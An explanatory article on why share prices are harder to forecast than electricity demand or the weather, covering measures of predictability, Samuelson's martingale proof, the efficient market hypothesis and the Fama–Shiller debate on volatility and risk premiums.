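# Why the stock market is hard to forecast, and why electricity demand and the weather are easier

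## What makes a time series hard to forecast, and how to measure it

A time series is a record of one quantity at successive moments, such as the daily closing price of a share, a country's hourly electricity use, or the temperature at an airport. Forecasting means estimating its later values from information available now. Textbooks and machine-learning papers often use share prices as the standard example of a series that almost nobody can predict, and electricity demand or the weather as examples that forecasters predict well.

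Share prices are harder to forecast than electricity demand or the weather, even though stock exchanges produce huge amounts of data and a good forecast would make its owner rich. The usual explanation is that the chance to profit makes prices harder to forecast, because traders act on any forecast worth having, and their buying or selling moves the price today instead of tomorrow. Judging that explanation requires a clear definition of "hard to forecast" and careful measurement, because several common measures make share prices look easy to forecast.

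### Conditions for an easy forecast

According to the second edition of *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, a textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, how predictable a quantity is depends on how well forecasters understand the factors behind it, how much data they have, and whether the forecasts can affect the outcome. The third edition adds how similar the future is to the past. In a podcast interview, Hyndman added a fifth condition, that the quantity should have little natural or unexplainable variation. Michael Gilliland wrote up the interview in SAS's *Hyndman's 5 Conditions for Easy Forecasting* (2021).

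Electricity demand usually meets the three original conditions. Temperature drives most of it, holidays and the state of the economy have smaller effects, and long records exist of both demand and weather. Currency exchange rates, which the textbook contrasts with electricity demand, meet only the condition about data. Economists don't understand well what moves them, and a well-publicized forecast that a currency will rise immediately changes what people will pay for it. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos conclude that a forecaster who predicts whether a rate will rise or fall tomorrow will be right about half the time. Hyndman extends the point to shares in his blog post *Why are some things easier to forecast than others?* He calls weather forecasts "amazingly accurate" given the complexity of the system, and writes that anyone who claims to forecast the stock market "deserves skepticism".

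The condition about feedback explains most of this contrast, because a forecast of rain doesn't affect the rain, but a forecast of sales or an exchange rate can change what happens. In Gilliland's example, a forecast of weak sales prompts a company to advertise, so sales pick up and the forecast turns out wrong. A forecast that the exchange rate will rise instead comes true too early, because the rate rises today and leaves no predictable change for tomorrow.

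The checklist is useful, but it gives no amounts, and its fifth condition nearly restates what it should explain. A lottery meets the other four conditions, yet nobody can predict the numbers. The organizers understand the mechanism completely, archives hold past draws, the future resembles the past, and forecasts don't influence the balls. Hyndman defines forecasting as estimating the probability distribution of something people will observe later, and by that definition a forecaster who gives each lottery number an equal chance has done the job perfectly. The lottery is hard to forecast because the distribution given everything people know is no narrower than the distribution given no information. One can measure how much the available information narrows the distribution.

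### Prices, returns and the no-change forecast

Write P(t) for the price of a share on day t. The return is the percentage change in the price over a period, here one day:

r(t) = (P(t) − P(t−1)) / P(t−1)

A random walk is a series whose next step is independent of all earlier steps. Each day's price is yesterday's price plus a fresh random draw, and the history of past draws is of no help with the next one. (For shares it is more realistic to let the percentage changes be the independent draws, since a one-dollar move means something different at $10 and at $500.)

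A martingale satisfies a weaker condition: its expected next value, given everything people know now, is its present value. Its steps average zero whatever came before, but their size may be predictable. For example, if a gambler bets on a fair coin every day and announces the stake the evening before, everyone knows how much the gambler will win or lose, but not which it will be. Share prices resemble a martingale more than a random walk, because large moves tend to follow large moves. The martingale is still an approximation, because share prices rise over the long run by something like 0.03% a day. Over a single day it is a very close one, since typical daily moves are 1%.

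For both kinds of series, today's value is the forecast of tomorrow's value with the smallest expected squared error. This is called the no-change or naive forecast. It takes almost no effort to produce, so it is a natural benchmark for more elaborate methods. It works badly for a seasonal series because, as *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasts, points out, it always lags behind the seasonal swing. The seasonal no-change forecast avoids this by repeating the latest observation from the same point in the cycle. For example, the forecast of electricity demand at 6 p.m. on Wednesday is the demand at 6 p.m. on Tuesday, or on the Wednesday before.

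The textbook's chapter on basic methods, *The forecaster's toolbox*, tries the no-change forecast on Google's daily closing price in 2015. If a pattern remained in the errors, a better method could exploit it, so the chapter uses the Ljung–Box test to check whether each day's error correlates with the errors of the ten preceding days. The p-value is 0.637, so pure noise would produce correlations at least this strong about 64% of the time. The no-change forecast therefore seems to have left no pattern to exploit.

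The test could easily miss a real correlation of 0.1 from one day to the next, because with some 250 errors, chance alone produces correlations of up to about 0.12 in either direction. It also detects only straight-line relations between one share's own successive errors. Google's 2015 prices are therefore consistent with either a random walk or a small amount of predictability.

### Why a small percentage error proves little

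Suppose a share's daily volatility (the standard deviation of its returns) is 1%. If the returns roughly follow a normal distribution, their average absolute size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the volatility, so a forecast of no change misses tomorrow's price by about 0.8% on average. Good day-ahead forecasts of a country's electricity demand usually miss by more than that. Percentage error therefore usually ranks the no-change forecast of the share price above good forecasts of electricity demand, even though demand is easier to predict.

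Percentage error is a poor measure of how hard a series is to forecast because it divides the miss by the level of the series, which has little to do with how far the series might have moved. Electricity demand can rise by a third or more between the early morning and the evening, so a forecast within 2% has accounted for nearly all of the movement. If a share price moves by 1%, a forecast of no change is off by only about 1%, but it has accounted for none of the movement. For temperature, the percentage even depends on the scale. A miss of one degree on a 10°C day is a 10% error in Celsius and a 0.35% error in kelvins.

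### The price-level illusion

A more respectable measure falls into the same hole. R² is the share of a series' variation that a forecast explains: one minus the sum of squared errors, divided by the sum of squared deviations of the series from its own average. Apply it to the no-change forecast of a random walk with n steps, each of variance σ². The errors are the steps themselves, so their squares add up to about nσ². The deviations from the average are much larger, because the walk drifts far from where it began, and their squares add up to about n²σ²/6. Hence

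R² ≈ 1 − nσ² / (n²σ²/6) = 1 − 6/n

Forecasting that each day's price will equal the previous day's gives an R² of about 0.99 over 600 trading days and 0.994 over 1,000. These values don't depend on the share's volatility. They are approximations for a typical long random walk, and a price that happens to wander little will give a lower value. The same forecast gets an R² of zero when scored on returns, because it predicts a return of zero every day.

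This arithmetic explains a common figure in weak papers on stock prediction. The figure plots predicted and actual prices over several years as two nearly overlapping lines, with an R² of 0.99 in the caption. Enlarged, the predicted line is usually the actual line shifted one day to the right. This can happen without cheating, because a neural network trained to minimize squared error on price levels will settle close to repeating the last price, which is by far its most useful input.

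R² on levels also barely differs between good and bad models. Over 1,000 days, a model that cut the squared errors of the no-change forecast by 1% would raise R² from 0.9940 to 0.9941. A model with squared errors 50% larger than those of the no-change forecast would still score 0.991.

Share forecasts face a harsher test than electricity forecasts because they have to predict the change in price, not just its level. A grid operator has to arrange enough generation to meet demand at 6 p.m., so a forecast of the level of demand is useful in itself. A trader buys at today's price, which everyone can see, and makes or loses money only on how the price changes afterward.

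### Skill, out-of-sample R² and intrinsic predictability

Skill puts the yardstick into the measure itself:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of a simple reference forecast)

If a model misses hourly electricity demand by 2% on average, and the seasonal no-change forecast misses it by 5%, the model's skill is 60%. If a model and the no-change forecast both miss a share price by 0.8%, the model's skill is zero. A negative skill means that the reference forecast was more accurate than the model. The choice of reference matters for electricity too, because a model that merely reproduces the daily cycle will have a high R² against average demand, even though the seasonal no-change forecast already reproduces that cycle.

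In finance the usual version is the out-of-sample R², which compares squared errors on data that the modeler did not use for fitting:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σ(r − r̄)²

Here r̂ is the model's forecast of the return r, and r̄ is the reference, either zero or the average return up to that date. With zero as the reference, this is almost the same as the skill of a price forecast against no-change, since the error in tomorrow's price is today's price times the error in the return. Testing out of sample matters because an ordinary regression of 250 daily returns on ten predictors unrelated to them will show an R² of about 4% on the data used for fitting, purely because it has fitted the noise. On new data, the same regression will score below zero on average.

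Skill and out-of-sample R² describe a particular model, and a poor score may be the model's fault. Intrinsic predictability describes the series. Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, define it by way of the best forecast that anyone could make. Under squared error that is E[y|x], the average value of the future y given the history x. Dividing the error that even this forecast leaves by the total variance, and subtracting from one, gives

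predictability = 1 − (smallest achievable mean squared error) / Var(y) = Var(E[y|x]) / Var(y)

The two expressions agree because the variance of y is the sum of the part that the best forecast explains and the part that it misses. The ratio is 1 when the history determines the future and 0 when the best forecast is the same whatever the history. The variance of y has to be stable, or the ratio can repeat the price-level illusion. For a random-walk price t steps after a known start, the ratio is (t−1)/t, or 99.9% after a thousand days, even though it is zero for the steps of the same walk.

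Nobody can compute this ratio directly, because nobody knows the true E[y|x] of a real series. Feng and colleagues approximate it by splitting a stretch of data into a history window and a future window and measuring, at each frequency, how much of the future's variation is linearly related to the history. They count the rest, plus any shift in the average level, as unpredictable. Their estimates are 0.75 to 0.83 for a dataset of electricity consumption and 0.23 to 0.35 for one of weather measurements. The minimum error implied by these estimates correlated with the actual errors of five forecasting models, mostly at around 0.8 or higher. But models can do better than this minimum. On the electricity data, over windows of 96 steps, the five models had an average squared error of 0.166, below the estimated minimum of 0.239. They had learned from many stretches of data and could use nonlinear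 patterns, whereas the estimate uses only linear relations within one stretch.

So a low estimate or a failed model shows only the limit of what one approach can get from one set of information. Another model or another input might do better. Feng and colleagues also found that predictability changes over time within a single series, which they call predictability drift, and that forecast errors rise sharply when predictability falls. An average over a long test period can hide both the months that were easy to forecast and the months that were hopeless.

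### Predictability as information

*On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) expresses the limit on forecast accuracy in terms of information theory, and covers whole probability distributions as well as single best guesses. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to tomorrow's outcomes and is scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability (or probability density, for a continuous quantity) assigned to what happens. A forecaster who always issues the long-run distribution has an average loss equal to the entropy of the series, H(Y). One who knows the true distribution given all current information has a smaller average loss, H(Y | information). The difference is the mutual information between the future and what the forecaster knows, and the paper shows that no method can improve on the long-run distribution by more than this. Any real forecast has an extra loss from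 the distance between its probabilities and the true ones. A bigger model can reduce this extra loss, but only new information can lower H(Y | information).

The unit is the nat, which is the bit's counterpart for natural logarithms; the outcome of one fair coin toss is worth 0.69 nats. When the future and the forecast follow a joint normal distribution, a standard formula links information to R²:

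information = −½ ln(1 − R²)

An R² of 1% thus amounts to about 0.005 nats per forecast, so it takes nearly 140 such forecasts to provide as much information as the result of one coin toss. Under the same assumption, R² also determines the proportion of days on which the forecast correctly predicts whether the value will be above or below average. We can use that proportion to measure how much better the forecast does than the coin in Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's comparison.

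| R² | Reduction in typical (root-mean-square) error | Direction right | Information per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 51.0% | 0.0005 nats |
| 1% | 0.5% | 53.2% | 0.005 nats |
| 10% | 5% | 60.2% | 0.05 nats |
| 80% | 55% | 85.2% | 0.8 nats |

Mutual information and R² can differ when a price is a martingale. If tomorrow's direction is a coin toss but tomorrow's volatility is predictable, the R² for returns is zero while the mutual information is positive, because a forecaster who knows a turbulent day is coming can correctly widen the forecast distribution. Share returns are therefore unpredictable in a narrower sense than lottery numbers, since past data can still help predict their spread.

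Catt also argues that how forecastable a series is depends on the horizon, and that forecastability need not decline steadily as the horizon lengthens. In an example with monthly data and a strong yearly pattern, the present is informative about the next four months, uninformative about months five to ten, and informative again around month twelve. Similarly, current hourly electricity demand is especially useful for predicting demand a day and a week ahead. In a random walk, past steps give no information about future steps at any horizon.

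### The spectral index and its trap

Some forecasters would like a single score that they can compute before fitting any model. Wang, Klee and Roos (2025), in *Time Series Forecastability Measures*, recommend one based on spectral entropy for companies that must forecast thousands of products. The procedure removes any trend and uses a Fourier transform to split the series into cycles of different lengths. It then takes p(i), the share of the total power that sits at frequency i, and computes the entropy of those shares:

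H = −Σ p(i) log p(i), and index = 1 − H / H(max)

H(max) is the entropy of a flat spectrum. Wang and colleagues write it as log 2π, the value for a continuous spectrum; with K separate frequencies it is log K. A clean sine wave concentrates its power at one frequency and scores close to 1. White noise, a series of unrelated draws, spreads its power evenly across frequencies and scores close to 0.

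In retail sales data from the M5 forecasting competition, levels of aggregation with higher scores on the index generally had lower forecast errors. The correlation between the scores and the percentage errors of the models that Wang and colleagues trained was about −0.9. Total daily sales scored 0.374, while individual products averaged 0.246. As a rule of thumb, Wang and colleagues take a score below 0.2 as a sign that a series is hard to forecast.

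Their trials ranged from sine waves through a chaotic system to white noise, but did not include a random walk, for which the index is misleading. The power of a random walk falls with the square of the frequency. In a sample of 1,000 days, about 61% of the power is in the slowest cycle, which lasts as long as the sample, and 83% is in the slowest three. The entropy is about 1.6 nats out of a possible 6.2, which gives an index of about 0.74, or 0.67 if a straight-line trend is removed first. The rule of thumb therefore wrongly rates a random-walk share price as far easier to forecast than the total sales of a retail chain. The price's daily changes, which are white noise, score zero apart from a few hundredths of sampling error.

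The index reflects persistence. A price that was high last month is probably still high this month, but the no-change forecast already uses that fact. Garland, James and Bradley (2014), in *Model-free quantification of time-series predictability*, start from a different idea of complexity and put the random walk at the other end of the scale, as "purely complex". Their measure is permutation entropy, which depends on how often each possible ordering of a few successive observations occurs, regardless of their values. Three successive values have six possible orderings, which are equally common in white noise. In a random walk, steady rises and steady falls each make up a quarter of the cases and the other four orderings an eighth each, which gives 97% of the maximum entropy. Garland and colleagues tested a weighted form of the measure on 120 recordings of computer-processor performance and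 found that it correlated with the errors of suitable forecasting methods.

A user can avoid this trap by also computing the spectral index on the changes in the series. A share price then loses nearly all of its score, while hourly electricity demand keeps most of its score because the spectrum of its hour-to-hour changes still has sharp peaks at the daily and weekly cycles.

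## Why competition among traders makes price changes hard to predict

Suppose a share trades at $100, and many traders learn that it will trade at $110 tomorrow. Anyone who buys at $100 will make 10% overnight, so they all try to buy at once, and no informed owner will sell for much less than $110. The price therefore rises to about $110 today, after which the news no longer helps traders forecast the next price change.

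The same thing happens when forecasts are uncertain. If traders think the share is equally likely to be worth $100 or $104 tomorrow, its average value tomorrow is $102. A buyer gains on average at any price below that, so traders bid the price up to about $102. It will still move by $2 tomorrow, but nobody can predict whether it will rise or fall.

Not every trader has to know the news, because a few with enough money can keep buying until the expected gain is gone. In practice, they stop a little earlier, because information and trading cost money. After that, only information that the traders didn't have can move the price. This argument applies to the direction of price changes, not their size. A trader who knows that a court will rule on a company's main patent tomorrow, but doesn't know what it will decide, can expect a large move without having a reason to prefer buying the share to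 selling it.

### From Bachelier to Samuelson

In his 1900 doctoral thesis on speculation, the French mathematician Louis Bachelier built a theory of prices on the principle that speculation is a fair game, in which the speculator's expected profit is zero. Fama (1970) points out in *Efficient Capital Markets* that prices obeying this principle form a martingale.

Economists ignored Bachelier's thesis for some sixty years. Paul Samuelson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described its rediscovery to Merton (2018) in *Samuelson Interview*. The statistician Jimmy Savage had sent several economists a postcard asking who Bachelier was. Samuelson went to the MIT library for a popular book that Bachelier had written later, and found the thesis instead.

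There was plenty of evidence that price changes were hard to predict before there was a theory to explain it. In 1953 the statistician Maurice Kendall studied weekly changes in nineteen indices of British share prices and in the prices of cotton and wheat. To him, the prices looked as though a "Demon of Chance" drew a random number every week and added it to the current price. Kendall expected economists to reject the idea.

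Samuelson supplied the missing theory in 1965, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. According to Delcey's *Samuelson vs Fama on the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, Samuelson had probably worked it out in the late 1950s, but he hesitated to publish the result because it was so simple.

The proof concerns futures contracts, in which two people agree now on a price for delivery on a later date T. The spot price is the price for immediate delivery. S(T) is the spot price on the delivery date, F(t) is the futures price on day t, and I(t) is everything traders know on day t.

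On the delivery date itself, F(T) must equal S(T), because a contract for delivery today is the same thing as buying today, and any gap would be free money. Before that date nobody knows S(T). Samuelson assumes that competition drives the futures price to the average value that traders can expect:

F(t) = E[S(T) | I(t)]

Tomorrow's futures price will follow the same rule with tomorrow's information. Its expected value today is therefore

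E[F(t+1) | I(t)] = E[ E[S(T) | I(t+1)] | I(t) ] = E[S(T) | I(t)] = F(t)

So the expected change in the futures price is zero. The middle step uses the law of iterated expectations, under which today's best guess of what tomorrow's best guess will be is the same as today's best guess. Someone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow already has a reason to raise it today. The law requires only that traders still have today's information tomorrow.

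The mathematics allows almost any spot price, including one with seasons, trends or long cycles. The only economic assumption is the one about F(t), and it relies on competition among traders. A trader who buys below the expected price may still lose money, so the assumption requires traders who will take a risk for a small average gain.

### A forecastable quantity with an unforecastable price

Take a crop that spoils too fast to store. Let X(t) be the number of dollars by which its spot price in week t exceeds the usual price, and suppose that

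X(t+1) = 0.5 X(t) + shock(t+1)

Half of any excess disappears each week, and an unpredictable shock with an average of zero, such as a change in the weather, is added. (With a crop that keeps, traders could profit from a predictable rise in the spot price by buying the crop and storing it, so the spot price itself would become harder to predict.)

In week t, a futures contract for delivery in week T is worth 0.5^(T−t) × X(t) more than the usual price. The table shows a contract for delivery in week 3, with all prices in dollars above the usual price.

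| Week | Shock | Spot price | Forecast of next week's spot price | Futures price for week 3 | Change in futures price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 8.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 | |
| 1 | +2 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 | −1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 3 | +1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | +1.00 |

In week 0 everybody expects the spot price to fall by $4 over the next week. Over many weeks, a forecaster who knows the rule can explain 25% of the variance of the changes in the spot price and, if the shocks follow a normal distribution, will be right about their direction two times in three. The same forecaster can do nothing with the futures price, which changes by

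F(t+1) − F(t) = 0.5^(T−t−1) × shock(t+1)

X(t) has dropped out of the formula, leaving only the new shock. If the futures price in week 0 had been $8, the same as the spot price, a trader could have sold futures at $8 and expected to buy at delivery for $1. Rival sellers would have undercut one another until the futures price fell to $1.

The futures price in this example is a martingale but not a random walk, because the size of its moves is predictable. A $1 shock moves the futures price by 25 cents in the first week, 50 cents in the second and $1 in the last. Commodity traders call this growth in volatility as delivery approaches the Samuelson effect.

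### Shares as bundles of dividends

Shares have no delivery date, but they pay dividends. Samuelson (1973), in *Proof That Properly Discounted Present Values of Assets Vibrate Randomly*, assumes that a share's price is the expected value of all its future dividends, discounted at the return r that investors require:

P(t) = E[D(t+1) | I(t)] / (1+r) + E[D(t+2) | I(t)] / (1+r)² + …

Each term works like a futures contract on a single dividend. Changes in the expected dividend are unpredictable, and the dividend is discounted by one less factor of 1+r each period, so the term's expected value grows at the rate r. The share's expected return, including dividends, is therefore r, whatever pattern the dividends follow.

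For example, suppose a company usually pays a dividend of $5 a share each year, half of any excess above that disappears each year, and investors require a 5% annual return. If the dividend were always $5, the share would be worth $100. Just after a dividend of $6.10, it is worth $101. Everyone can predict that the next dividend will be lower, at $5.55 on average, and that the price will slip to about $100.50. The $5.55 dividend less the 50-cent fall in price leaves an expected gain of $5.05, which is still 5% of $101. The predictable decline in dividends doesn't make the share a bad buy, because the price already allows for it.

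Samuelson writes that speculation can "whiten the spectrum" of price changes, making them resemble white noise even when the underlying economy has strong regularities. The theorem also doesn't rule out a minority of investors with better information or analysis earning more than the rest.

Samuelson warned in the 1965 paper that "from a nonempirical base of axioms, you never get empirical results," a passage his former student Merton (1985) quotes in *On the Current State of the Stock Market Rationality Hypothesis*. As Delcey recounts, Samuelson added that the theorem doesn't prove that real markets work well or that speculation benefits society, and he left open whether the probabilities traders assign are good ones. He also denied that a random walk is a sign of competition. The sales of a monopolist who sells at a fixed price to many independent customers may also resemble a random walk.

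Holbrook Working, a Stanford economist who had studied wheat prices since the 1930s, argued in a 1961 letter to Samuelson that no real market can be perfect, so a test that finds price changes to be purely random must be too weak.

### Three degrees of efficiency

In his survey, Fama turned this theory into a programme of tests. He called a market efficient if prices always "fully reflect" the available information, and he sorted the tests by the kind of information involved. The weak form of the efficient market hypothesis covers only past prices. The semi-strong form adds all other public information, such as company accounts and announcements. The strong form adds information that only some people have, such as managers and other insiders. A market that is efficient in the strong form is also efficient in the other two.

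To test the weak form, Fama measured the correlation between successive daily price changes for the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, mostly from 1957 to 1962. The average correlation was 0.026. Eleven of the 30 correlations were more than twice their standard error, compared with the one or two normally expected by chance, so there was probably some dependence. But a correlation of 0.06 explains only 0.36% of the variation in the next day's price change, and Fama doubted that anybody could build a very profitable trading system on such a weak relationship.

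The evidence on the other forms is more mixed, according to Franzoni's (2026) review in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis*. In 1969 Fama and three colleagues found that share prices had fully absorbed the news in a stock split by the time it became public. But after surprisingly good or bad earnings announcements, prices kept drifting in the direction of the surprise, although this drift has shrunk in recent years. The strong form fails. Prices begin to rise several days before a company announces good news, which suggests that somebody is trading on it, but they still jump on the day of the announcement, so the earlier price can't have reflected everything insiders knew.

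None of this would have shocked Fama, whose survey calls the hypothesis an "extreme null" that nobody should expect to be literally true.

### Why an efficient market need not follow a random walk

In *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Fama tells Walker that it is false to treat the efficient market hypothesis and the random walk as the same claim, as many textbooks do. Samuelson didn't believe in the random walk. He told Merton that if prices followed a true random walk, a pea would eventually sell for as much as a Cadillac.

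A market is efficient as long as nobody can use available information to earn more than a fair return. Large daily moves tend to cluster, but this isn't evidence against efficiency. The later moves are as likely to be down as up, so a trader can't profit from them by buying or selling the share. Fama suggests that large moves cluster because traders can't always judge important news precisely at first, so the price sometimes overshoots and sometimes undershoots.

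Expected returns can also change over time even in an efficient market. For instance, this week's return on US Treasury bills is a good guide to next week's, because interest rates change slowly. This gives no trader an advantage, since every lender can see the rate.

Uncorrelated price changes don't rule out profitable trading either. In an example from Fama, every pair of price changes is uncorrelated, yet a trader could make money. The first two moves are coin tosses, and the third is a rise if they matched and a fall if they differed. The first two moves together determine the third, though neither helps predict it alone. A test for correlation between pairs of days, like the Ljung–Box test on Google's share price, would not detect this pattern.

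### The joint hypothesis problem

To test whether investors can earn more than a fair return, analysts need a model of the return that investors should expect for a share's risk. The abnormal return is the share's actual return minus this expected return. Under the efficient market hypothesis, nobody can predict abnormal returns from the information being tested. If abnormal returns are predictable, either the market is inefficient or the model is wrong, and the test can't show which. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem.

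In Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency*, Clifford Asness and John Liew use the capital asset pricing model as their example. In this model, a share's expected return depends only on its beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the whole market. Suppose the shares of small companies have earned 3% a year more than their betas justify. Investors may neglect small companies and price them too low. Or small companies may be risky in some way that beta doesn't capture, such as a tendency to go bankrupt in recessions, and the extra 3% compensates investors for that risk. Both explanations could be true. More data on the returns would measure the 3% more exactly but wouldn't show what causes it.

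The choice of model for normal returns can decide the result of an efficiency test over ten years, but it matters much less over short periods. Franzoni puts the average daily return on the market at about 0.04%, so if a share jumps 8% in the hour after an announcement, no plausible model can account for the jump. Event studies, which measure price changes around announcements, are therefore the cleanest tests of efficiency.

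Merton argues that the hypothesis is still meaningful even though failed tests can be explained away. It implies that prices don't depend heavily on anything other than companies' future payments and the rate at which investors discount them, and that investors can't regularly spot large gaps between price and value. Campbell, who reviewed the work behind the 2013 Nobel prize in economics, calls the problem as much an opportunity as an obstacle, because each failed test also teaches economists something about how investors price risk.

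### Why almost any price looks like a martingale from day to day

Samuelson's theorem assumes that the required return is constant, or at least known. *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy* (Lucas, 1978) shows that if people dislike risk, prices needn't be martingales even when the market works perfectly. People value a payment more if it arrives in hard times, so the expected return on a share changes with their circumstances. Real share prices still pass martingale tests rather well.

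*Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices* (Sims, 1980) explains why price changes are hard to predict over short intervals. Over a short interval of length v, the expected return is roughly proportional to v, so the variance of the predictable part is proportional to v². News arrives at a fairly steady rate, so the variance of the unpredictable part is proportional to v. As the interval shrinks, v² becomes negligible compared with v, and the predictable share of the variance goes to zero.

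Suppose news gives the market a volatility of 16% a year, and the expected return varies slowly around its average with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points a year. That is a lot of variation, enough for the expected return to be 2% in some years and 10% in others. R² is then v / (16 + v) for a horizon of v years.

| Horizon | Typical size of the predictable part | Typical size of the news | R² |
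|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.016% | 1.0% | 0.025% |
| One month | 0.33% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| One year | 4% | 16% | 6% |
| Five years | 20% | 36% | 24% |

The last row overstates how well returns can be forecast, because the expected return would probably drift back toward its average within five years. But the pattern is still the opposite of the one for weather forecasts, which are good for tomorrow and poor for a day next year.

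Sims found a similar pattern in US interest rates from 1949 to 1979. Past share prices reduced the error in forecasting the three-month Treasury bill rate one month ahead by only about 5%, but a shock to share prices had a large effect on longer-range forecasts of the rate. He warned economists not to assume that a martingale model that works from month to month also works for long-range forecasts.

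Price changes can be hard to predict even when a market isn't efficient. The market needs to have little friction from trading costs, sticky prices or monopoly, and nobody can be able to make riskless profits, but investors don't have to value the future correctly. Sims observes that any smooth weighted average of expected future values will look like a martingale over short intervals, even if the weights are wrong. If investors discounted dividends at 3% a year when the risk called for 6%, share prices would be far too high, yet returns would fall short by only about 0.012% a day, too little for tests on daily prices to detect.

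### Prices that are unpredictable and perhaps still wrong

Robert Shiller, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Fama and Lars Peter Hansen, has as his main objection to the efficient market hypothesis that unpredictable short-run returns leave open whether the level of prices makes sense. In his Nobel lecture, *Speculative Asset Prices* (2014), he calls the low R² in short-run tests "neither surprising nor interesting", because if daily returns were substantially predictable, it would be too easy to get rich within a year. Passing such tests shows that people don't miss easy chances to make money fast.

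If the proper value of the whole market were 30% below its price and a fifth of the gap closed every year, the correction would cost investors about 6% in the first year, or 0.024% a day. The market typically moves 1% a day. Even if the loss continued at that rate, it would take about 28 years of returns to distinguish it from zero with the usual statistical confidence, but half of the gap would close in about three. Collecting prices every minute wouldn't help, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many years the prices cover. Shiller therefore wanted a different kind of test.

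He found one in the size of price movements. Shiller, in *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (1981), starts from the same formula as Samuelson's theorem for shares, with a constant discount rate. Let P*(t) be the discounted value of the dividends that companies actually went on to pay. If the price P(t) is the best forecast of P*(t), then P* = P + u, where the forecast error u is uncorrelated with P. The variances therefore add up:

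Var(P*) = Var(P) + Var(u), so Var(P) ≤ Var(P*)

A good forecast must vary less than the thing it forecasts, because part of the outcome always comes as a surprise. Rainfall forecasts, for example, should vary less than rainfall. Likewise, if stock prices were good forecasts of later dividends, they would vary less than the discounted value of those dividends. But over about a century of US data, Shiller found that this value followed a smooth path while prices rose and fell steeply around it. He estimated that prices were five to thirteen times too volatile for news about dividends to explain.

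Other evidence supported this. Merton, who was defending market rationality, describes a study by Kenneth French and Richard Roll of a period in the 1960s when the US stock market closed on Wednesdays. Share prices varied less over spans that included a closed Wednesday, although businesses and government offices were open and presumably producing as much news as usual. Trading itself seemed to create volatility, although closing the exchange does reduce the news a little, because investors also get information from prices. Merton also concedes that even financial journalists often can't find an event important enough to explain a 2% market move in a day.

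Merton notes that Shiller's test assumes a constant expected real return and dividends that fluctuate around a fixed growth trend. The second assumption is doubtful, because managers try to keep dividends smooth and may change them permanently when the outlook changes. A century in which dividends happened to stay near their trend may therefore understate the range of outcomes that investors had reason to fear or hope for.

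In reply, Fama challenged the assumption that expected returns are constant. If investors demand higher returns in bad times, prices will fall even when nobody expects lower dividends, and later returns will be correspondingly higher. According to Delcey, Fama argued in his 1991 review of the evidence that irrational deviations from value can't be distinguished from rational changes in expected returns. The joint hypothesis problem therefore also applies to volatility tests.

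A small change in the return investors require can cause a large change in share prices. If dividends grow by 2% a year forever and investors require a 6% annual return, a share is worth 25 times next year's dividend. If they come to require only 5%, it is worth about 33 times the dividend, a third more. The lower return is almost impossible to see in daily price changes. But Shiller can use the same arithmetic to argue that investors in a boom are wrong to accept 5%, or don't realize that they are accepting it.

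The economist John Cochrane showed that volatility tests and regressions of returns are equivalent. In a 2013 essay on Shiller's work, he traces how the dispute over volatility became one about discount rates. If prices are high relative to dividends and dividends don't later grow faster, returns must be low unless prices rise forever. Excess volatility and predictable long-run returns are therefore two ways of describing the same fact. Commenting on the Nobel lectures, Cochrane (2013) asks how the failure of one model of expected returns can show that every possible model fails, and so that "people are a little crazy". Shiller answers that the tests examine the same hypothesis but can differ in their power to reject it when it is false.

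Fama and Shiller have each conceded some points. Fama and Kenneth French found that returns over several years are partly predictable, for instance from the ratio of dividends to prices. In 1991 Fama hoped for a coherent account of expected returns and the real economy, but said economists might become convinced that none was possible. He conceded less about bubbles. "I think most bubbles are twenty-twenty hindsight," he said in a 2010 interview that Econlib quotes, because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the others. Shiller accepts that short-run returns are nearly unpredictable and doesn't think that bubbles require crazy investors. He says stories that justify rising prices spread like an epidemic, and each one sounds plausible at the time. He leaves it to the profession to judge his volatility tests.

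Who is right about market efficiency hardly matters for forecasting next week's return. Charron (2017) argues in *Inefficient Debate* that much of the disagreement comes from confusing what he calls technical efficiency, which means that a market is hard to beat, with fundamental efficiency, which means that its prices are right. Economists often assume without testing it that the first implies the second. Fama has a strong case that skilled investors rarely beat the market, but this doesn't establish that the market was correctly priced in 1929 or 2000.

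Samuelson ended up between the two. He thought that markets price individual shares well relative to one another but that the market as a whole can stray far from any sensible value, and Shiller and Jeeman Jung later published a test that supported this view. A plausible reason for the difference is that it is less risky to trade against a mistake in the price of one share than in the price of the whole market. A trader who thinks one oil company is too expensive can sell its shares, buy those of a similar company, and lose little if oil prices or the whole market move, but one who thinks every share is too expensive has nothing comparable to buy and may have to wait years for prices to fall.

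## How much predictability an efficient market can leave

Returns can stay slightly predictable even when many competent traders look for patterns, because investors want higher returns for bearing risk at some times than at others, and because research and trading cost money. How much predictability can survive depends on how much profit it would bring, since large and easy profits attract competitors.

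### Risk premiums that change over time

A risk premium is the extra return that investors expect for holding something risky instead of a safe asset. As Fama argued in reply to Shiller, share prices fall when investors start to demand a larger premium, and later returns are higher.

Eraker (2025), in *Predictability Puzzles*, puts this into an equation. If extra risk has pushed the price down by d percent, and a fraction ρ of that risk remains after each month, the expected recovery over the next h months is roughly

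d × (1 − ρ^h)

For example, if the price has fallen by 10% and ρ is 0.97, investors can expect to gain 0.3% in the first month, 3.1% in the first year and 8.4% over five years, on top of the usual return.

The fall in the price also raises the dividend yield, the ratio of dividends to prices that Fama and French used to predict returns. Anyone can look up the yield, but to earn the extra return, an investor has to hold shares in a recession, when their job or business may also be at risk. Competition therefore won't necessarily remove the pattern.

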